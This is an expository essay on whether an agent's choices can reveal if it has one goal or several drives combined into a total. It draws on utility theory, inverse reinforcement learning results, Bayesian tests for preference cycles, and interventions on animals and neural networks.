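Suppose an agent has complete and transitive preferences over a finite list of options. A search can start at any option and keep moving to one the agent likes less. Transitivity prevents the search from returning to an option it has left, and the list is finite, so the search must stop at an option the agent ranks no higher than any other. That option gets the number 1, as do any others the agent ranks level with it, and all of them are removed from the list. The agent's preferences among the remaining options are still complete and transitive, so the same search finds a new lowest option, which gets the number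 2. Repeating these steps until the list is empty gives every option a number.

These numbers are a utility function. Two options with the same number were at the bottom of the same list, so the agent is indifferent between them. If b has a higher number than a, then b was on the list but not at the bottom when a was at the bottom, so the agent prefers b to a. For the foraging animal, which ranks the places B, A, C from best to worst, the numbers are 3 for B, 2 for A and 1 for C.

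Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. A customer wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. She uses two criteria in strict order of priority, but a single number for each seat can represent her preferences, from 1 for the far right of the front row to 2,000 for the far left of the back row. The formula 50 × row − column + 1 gives the same numbers, with rows counted from the front and columns from the left, so her choices also fit a weighted sum. Nobody could tell from her choice of seat whether she consults one criterion and then the other, adds them up, or reads off a single score.

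### Splitting one number into many

Any utility function U splits into as many components as one likes. Choose n − 1 component utilities and n weights in any way at all, as long as the last weight is not zero, and let the last component make up the difference:

uₙ(x) = [U(x) − w₁u₁(x) − … − wₙ₋₁uₙ₋₁(x)] / wₙ.

The weighted sum of the n components is then U(x) for every option. For example, the foraging animal's totals of 2.05, 2.10 and 1.85 could come from two drives with weights of 0.5 each. One, for shade, scores A and B at 0 and C at 5. The other scores A at 4.1, B at 4.2 and C at −1.3. These drives score C very differently, but they produce the same totals as food, safety and novelty. An animal with a single drive that scored the options at 2.05, 2.10 and 1.85 would also make the same choices.

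More precise data about the total doesn't identify the separate drives. If the observer offers gambles, the animal's choices might show that A is worth exactly as much as an 80 percent chance of B and a 20 percent chance of C. This fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between the totals as well as their order. But whatever values the observer assumes for the other drives, the last drive can still be set to make up the difference between their sum and the total.

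When an agent makes one choice after another, its choices don't fully determine even the total. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to work out an agent's reward from its behavior. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a 2002 result by Magnac and Thesmar that, in a given environment, behavior determines the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". Suppose each place has an arbitrary number, and an animal loses a place's number when it leaves and gains the next place's number, discounted like any other later reward. Over a long route, everything cancels except the number of the place where the animal started, which it cannot change. The added rewards therefore never affect where it goes.

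An observer might try to narrow the possibilities by looking for a natural way to split the reward into components. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, note that the reward in any reinforcement learning problem has an "endless array" of decompositions. For example, each of n components could get an equal share of the reward, or one could get all of it and the others nothing. To choose among decompositions, Grimm and Singh require that a system pursuing one component collect as little as possible of the others.

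In Grimm and Singh's simplest test, a five-by-five grid had a reward in each corner. When they asked for two components, each covered half of the grid. With three, one covered the top half and the other two covered a bottom corner each. With four, each covered one corner. They chose the number of components every time, so the method could not discover it. The decomposition also depends on which rewards an agent can collect separately in a particular environment, and these need not match the agent's drives. Grimm and Singh prove that, under certain conditions, the best decomposition never divides one source of reward between two components. The foraging animal's three drives each give every place a score, so this method would not recover them.

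Another way to narrow the possibilities is to assume that each drive responds to one feature of the options. Gerard Debreu proved a relevant result in 1960 for options that vary continuously and freely in at least three features that matter to the agent. If the agent's trade-offs among some features never depend on the levels of the rest, its preferences fit a sum with one term for each feature. The terms are unique apart from their units and zero points, so an observer could work them out from choices. But the number of terms may differ from the number of drives. For example, a traveler who wants only to save money has one drive but adds up three terms, the fare, the hotel bill and the price of meals.

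### Thirty triples without a cycle

Choices can still shift the odds between hypotheses that predict cycles at different rates. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.5 to the agent having one goal, 0.25 to it having several drives that it adds up with fixed weights, and 0.25 to it having several drives that vote on each pair of options. The agent then chooses between the pairs in thirty separate sets of three options, and its choices form no cycle in any set.

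If the agent makes no errors, this result is certain under both the one-goal and summed-drives hypotheses. If voting drives have a 1/18 chance of producing a cycle in each set, the figure for three equally weighted drives that rank at random, the probability of thirty sets without a cycle is (17/18)³⁰, or about 0.18. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the result under that hypothesis yields 0.5, 0.25 and 0.045, and dividing these by their total of 0.795 gives the posteriors.

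| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of no cycle | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | 0.50 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Summed drives | 0.25 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Voting drives | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

One goal has become more likely, but only because voting has become less likely. The odds of one goal against summed drives remain 2 to 1. With more triples without cycles, the probability of one goal would approach two thirds but never exceed it. Given the same evidence, an observer who started with probabilities of 0.1 for one goal and 0.45 each for summed drives and voting would end up with 0.71 for summed drives.

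The thirty triples are much stronger evidence against an agent that has no preferences at all. If such an agent chose at random, each triple would have a one in four chance of a cycle, and the chance of no cycles in thirty triples would be about 0.0002. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that behavior can never strictly exclude an agent with no preferences, because every choice is equally good to it.

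### What the independence assumption hides

The figure of 0.18 assumes that the thirty triples are independent, but in practice they often overlap. Osborne and Rubinstein report a survey that asked people to compare nine vacation packages, two at a time. That takes 36 questions and gives 84 triples, but each question belongs to seven of them. At most twelve triples can be chosen so that no two share a question, and even those share packages. Counting the absence of cycles among nine options as 84 independent successes would therefore greatly overstate the evidence. Thirty triples with no options in common would require ninety options.

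Even if the observer used ninety options, the same drives would rank all of them. If the drives mostly agree, or if their rankings are single-peaked, as they were for distances from the river, the agent will show no cycle in any triple, and all thirty triples will lack cycles for the same reason. Suppose the observer thinks there is an even chance that voting drives are of this harmless kind, and that otherwise they rank at random. The probability of thirty triples without a cycle then rises from 0.18 to 0.59, and the posterior for voting is 0.16 instead of 0.06. This posterior never falls below one seventh, however many random triples the observer adds.

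Triples chosen to provoke a cycle make a stronger test than random ones. If the observer suspects that the animal chooses by a vote among drives for food, safety and novelty, she can look for three places that these drives rank in a rotating pattern, like A, B and C. A voting animal with those drives is then certain to cycle. Even if she allows a 10 percent chance of seeing no cycle because she has misjudged the drives, a single triple without a cycle lowers the probability of voting from 0.25 to 0.03. It would take about forty random triples without a cycle to lower it as far.

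Other ways of combining drives require different tests. For example, an observer needs options like Tversky's gambles to detect an agent that ignores small differences on its most important drive. Each well-designed test that finds no cycle is evidence against some way of combining drives. But these tests can't help distinguish an agent that sums its drives from one with a single goal, because neither ever produces a cycle.

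Errors might change those odds. In the vacation survey, many of the people who answered consistently could have been following a simple principle, such as looking only at the price, or choosing by city and breaking ties by the food. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that such principles may be easier to apply consistently than complex ones. If people with a single criterion produce a cycle on 1 percent of triples and people who add up several criteria do so on 3 percent, thirty triples without a cycle would raise the odds of a single criterion from 2 to 1 to about 3.7 to 1. This would be evidence of a rule that is easy to apply more than of few drives, and an observer could use it only if she already knew both error rates.

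### Cycles without several drives

Cyclic choices also do not show that an agent has several drives, because an agent with one goal can choose in cycles. An agent with one fixed ranking may do so because of noise. Someone who wants only money may choose in cycles among the gambles of Steinhaus and Trybuła, and an animal that seeks only energy may do so among berries, nuts and roots.

Wording alone can cause inconsistency. Of about 1,300 people who had answered the vacation survey by April 2018, only 15 percent never violated transitivity. The median person violated it in six of the 84 triples, whereas someone choosing at random among the three permitted answers (better, worse or equally good) would do so in about 44. A quarter of the participants were inconsistent about three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. Almost everyone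 was indifferent between the identical packages, so these people must have judged the third package differently against each description, which is hard to explain by two competing drives.

### Changing the agent

If an observer can't learn more by changing the options, they can change the agent instead. If someone removes the foraging animal's food drive, the totals become 0.85 for A, 1.30 for B and 1.45 for C, so the order changes from B, A, C to C, B, A. If the animal had only one drive, weakening it would multiply every score by the same number and keep the order the same, and removing it would leave the animal indifferent among the three places.

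Varying the strength of the food drive gradually gives a more detailed prediction. With the weights on safety and novelty fixed at 0.35 and 0.25, the order depends on the weight on food as follows.

| Weight on food | Order |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | C, B, A |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | B, C, A |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | B, A, C |
| Above 0.45 | A, B, C |

If an experimenter gradually altered one part of the animal's brain and saw these four orders in this sequence, that would be good evidence that the part contributes a food score to a larger total, even though the animal's preferences never formed a cycle.

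The experimenter could still be mistaken about what she altered. An animal might want only to survive, and estimate its chances in each place from the food, safety and novelty there (new places may hold something useful). If its estimates happen to match the totals, then making it blind to food changes its order to C, B, A, just as removing a food drive would. She would think she had removed a drive when she had removed a belief. Researchers found eleven channels in the maze-solving network that tracked the location of the cheese, and they could partly steer the network by changing them. This shows that the network used the location of the cheese, but a network whose only goal was cheese would use it too.

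The observer can break the link between food and survival to tell a belief from a drive. An animal that wants only to survive should stop going to A for food once it learns that the food there no longer nourishes it. An animal with a separate food drive may keep going there for the taste. The observer may have to wait for this difference to appear, because the first animal may be slow to learn that the food has changed.

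Removing a drive can also have unintended effects. A drug that suppresses hunger may make an animal drowsy, and deleting part of a network may disturb other computations that rely on the same units. One way to check for such effects is to compare options that are equal on the removed drive. Place E had as much food as A and was safer, so removing only the food drive should leave the preference for E over A intact.

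Hunger is a gentler way to change one weight, and an observer can track the change by measuring trade-off rates. At the usual weights, the animal will give up about 1.14 points of safety for a point of food (0.4 divided by 0.35), and 1.4 points of novelty for a point of safety. If hunger doubles the weight on food, the animal will give up about 2.29 points of safety for a point of food, but still 1.4 points of novelty for a point of safety. This pattern suggests that food contributes separately to the total, and that the animal's state can raise this contribution without changing the others. The observer has to measure all the rates before the animal's state changes again.

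A single goal can also make preferences shift with hunger. An animal that wants only to survive should value food more when it is hungry, because a meal then improves its chances more. Shifts that don't serve the goal are better evidence of separate drives. If a hungry shopper buys more food than usual for next week, when she will be no hungrier than usual, a separate food drive is a natural explanation, though she may have misjudged how much she will eat.

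The remaining method is to look inside the agent for parts that each score every option, and for a later stage that adds the scores. In a network whose last step adds logits, a researcher can often work out how much each part adds to the logit for each action. But this is only one of infinitely many ways to split the total, and a part that contributes to a logit is not necessarily a drive. A network with one goal will also represent food if food serves that goal, and some of what a researcher finds may not affect the network's choices. Inspection is therefore most convincing when combined with removal. A researcher could find a part that seems to score the options by food, alter only that part, and check whether the order changes as predicted in the table.

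Chawla and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 14B was confused about Denver, which suggests how this kind of check could mislead. In the model's choices, 13.8 percent of triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7 percent of all city triples. An internal state that moved Denver up the ranking would be the source of a cycle, but probably not a drive.

### Whether the difference is real

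Someone might object that an agent that acts exactly like a single-goal agent is one. Amin and Singh hold a version of this view about reinforcement learners. They call two reward functions *behaviorally equivalent* if an agent would behave the same way under either in every environment with the same states, and they regard such functions as different representations of the same incentives. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, since only the unit and the zero point have changed. By this standard, an agent that adds up several drives with fixed weights is the same as a single-goal agent whose rewards equal those totals.

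One could reply that the two would behave differently in new situations, and Amin and Singh provide some support for this. They distinguish equivalent rewards from rewards that an observer can't yet tell apart because she has seen the agent in only one environment. In a maze with a single route, for instance, an agent may act the same whether it wants the cheese at the end or the warmth there. A second maze with the cheese and the warmth in different places would show which it wants. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead from one state to another can recover the reward, apart from its unit and zero point, by observing the agent in a small number of such environments.

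But this only distinguishes one total from another. Suppose the observer explains the order B, A, C by a single goal, shade, and then offers the animal a new place, F, which has no shade but scores 1 on food and 3 on both safety and novelty. The weighted sum puts F first, with 2.20, whereas an animal that wanted only shade would put it last. If the animal chooses F, shade was not its only goal. The objector can answer that the single goal was the total, and no new place will refute that, because the total predicts every choice.

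New situations can distinguish the two descriptions only if they change the agent. The single-goal description needs a new utility function after a meal and another after damage to the food drive, and it predicts neither in advance. The several-drives description changes one weight and predicts the resulting order. The objector could include the agent's state in the options, so that a single function scores both "A while hungry" and "A after a meal". This is reasonable for hunger. It is much less reasonable for damage, because few people would say that an animal's goals include a ranking of places that applies after brain surgery, and a function that covers such cases only records what the animal does.

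I think the objection succeeds for an agent whose weights could never change, because nothing observable would then depend on whether it had one goal or several. But hunger can change an animal's weights, and developers can change a network's by retraining or editing it. A developer who assumed that a network had one goal and weakened part of the network might expect its preference order to stay B, A, C, and find that it had changed to C, B, A.

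Several drives may also settle into something close to a single goal. An agent that cares about dogs and diamonds might daydream about dogs at work, earn less, and end up with fewer of both. Both drives would do better if the agent stopped letting one interfere with the other, and some shard theorists expect agents that can modify themselves to reach such an arrangement. They expect it to cover mainly the situations the agent thinks it will meet, since planning for very unlikely ones wastes effort. Such an agent would choose as if it had one goal in familiar situations, but its separate drives might affect its choices in unfamiliar ones. An observer who has found no cycles in its ordinary choices would therefore learn most from choices unlike any the agent has faced before.
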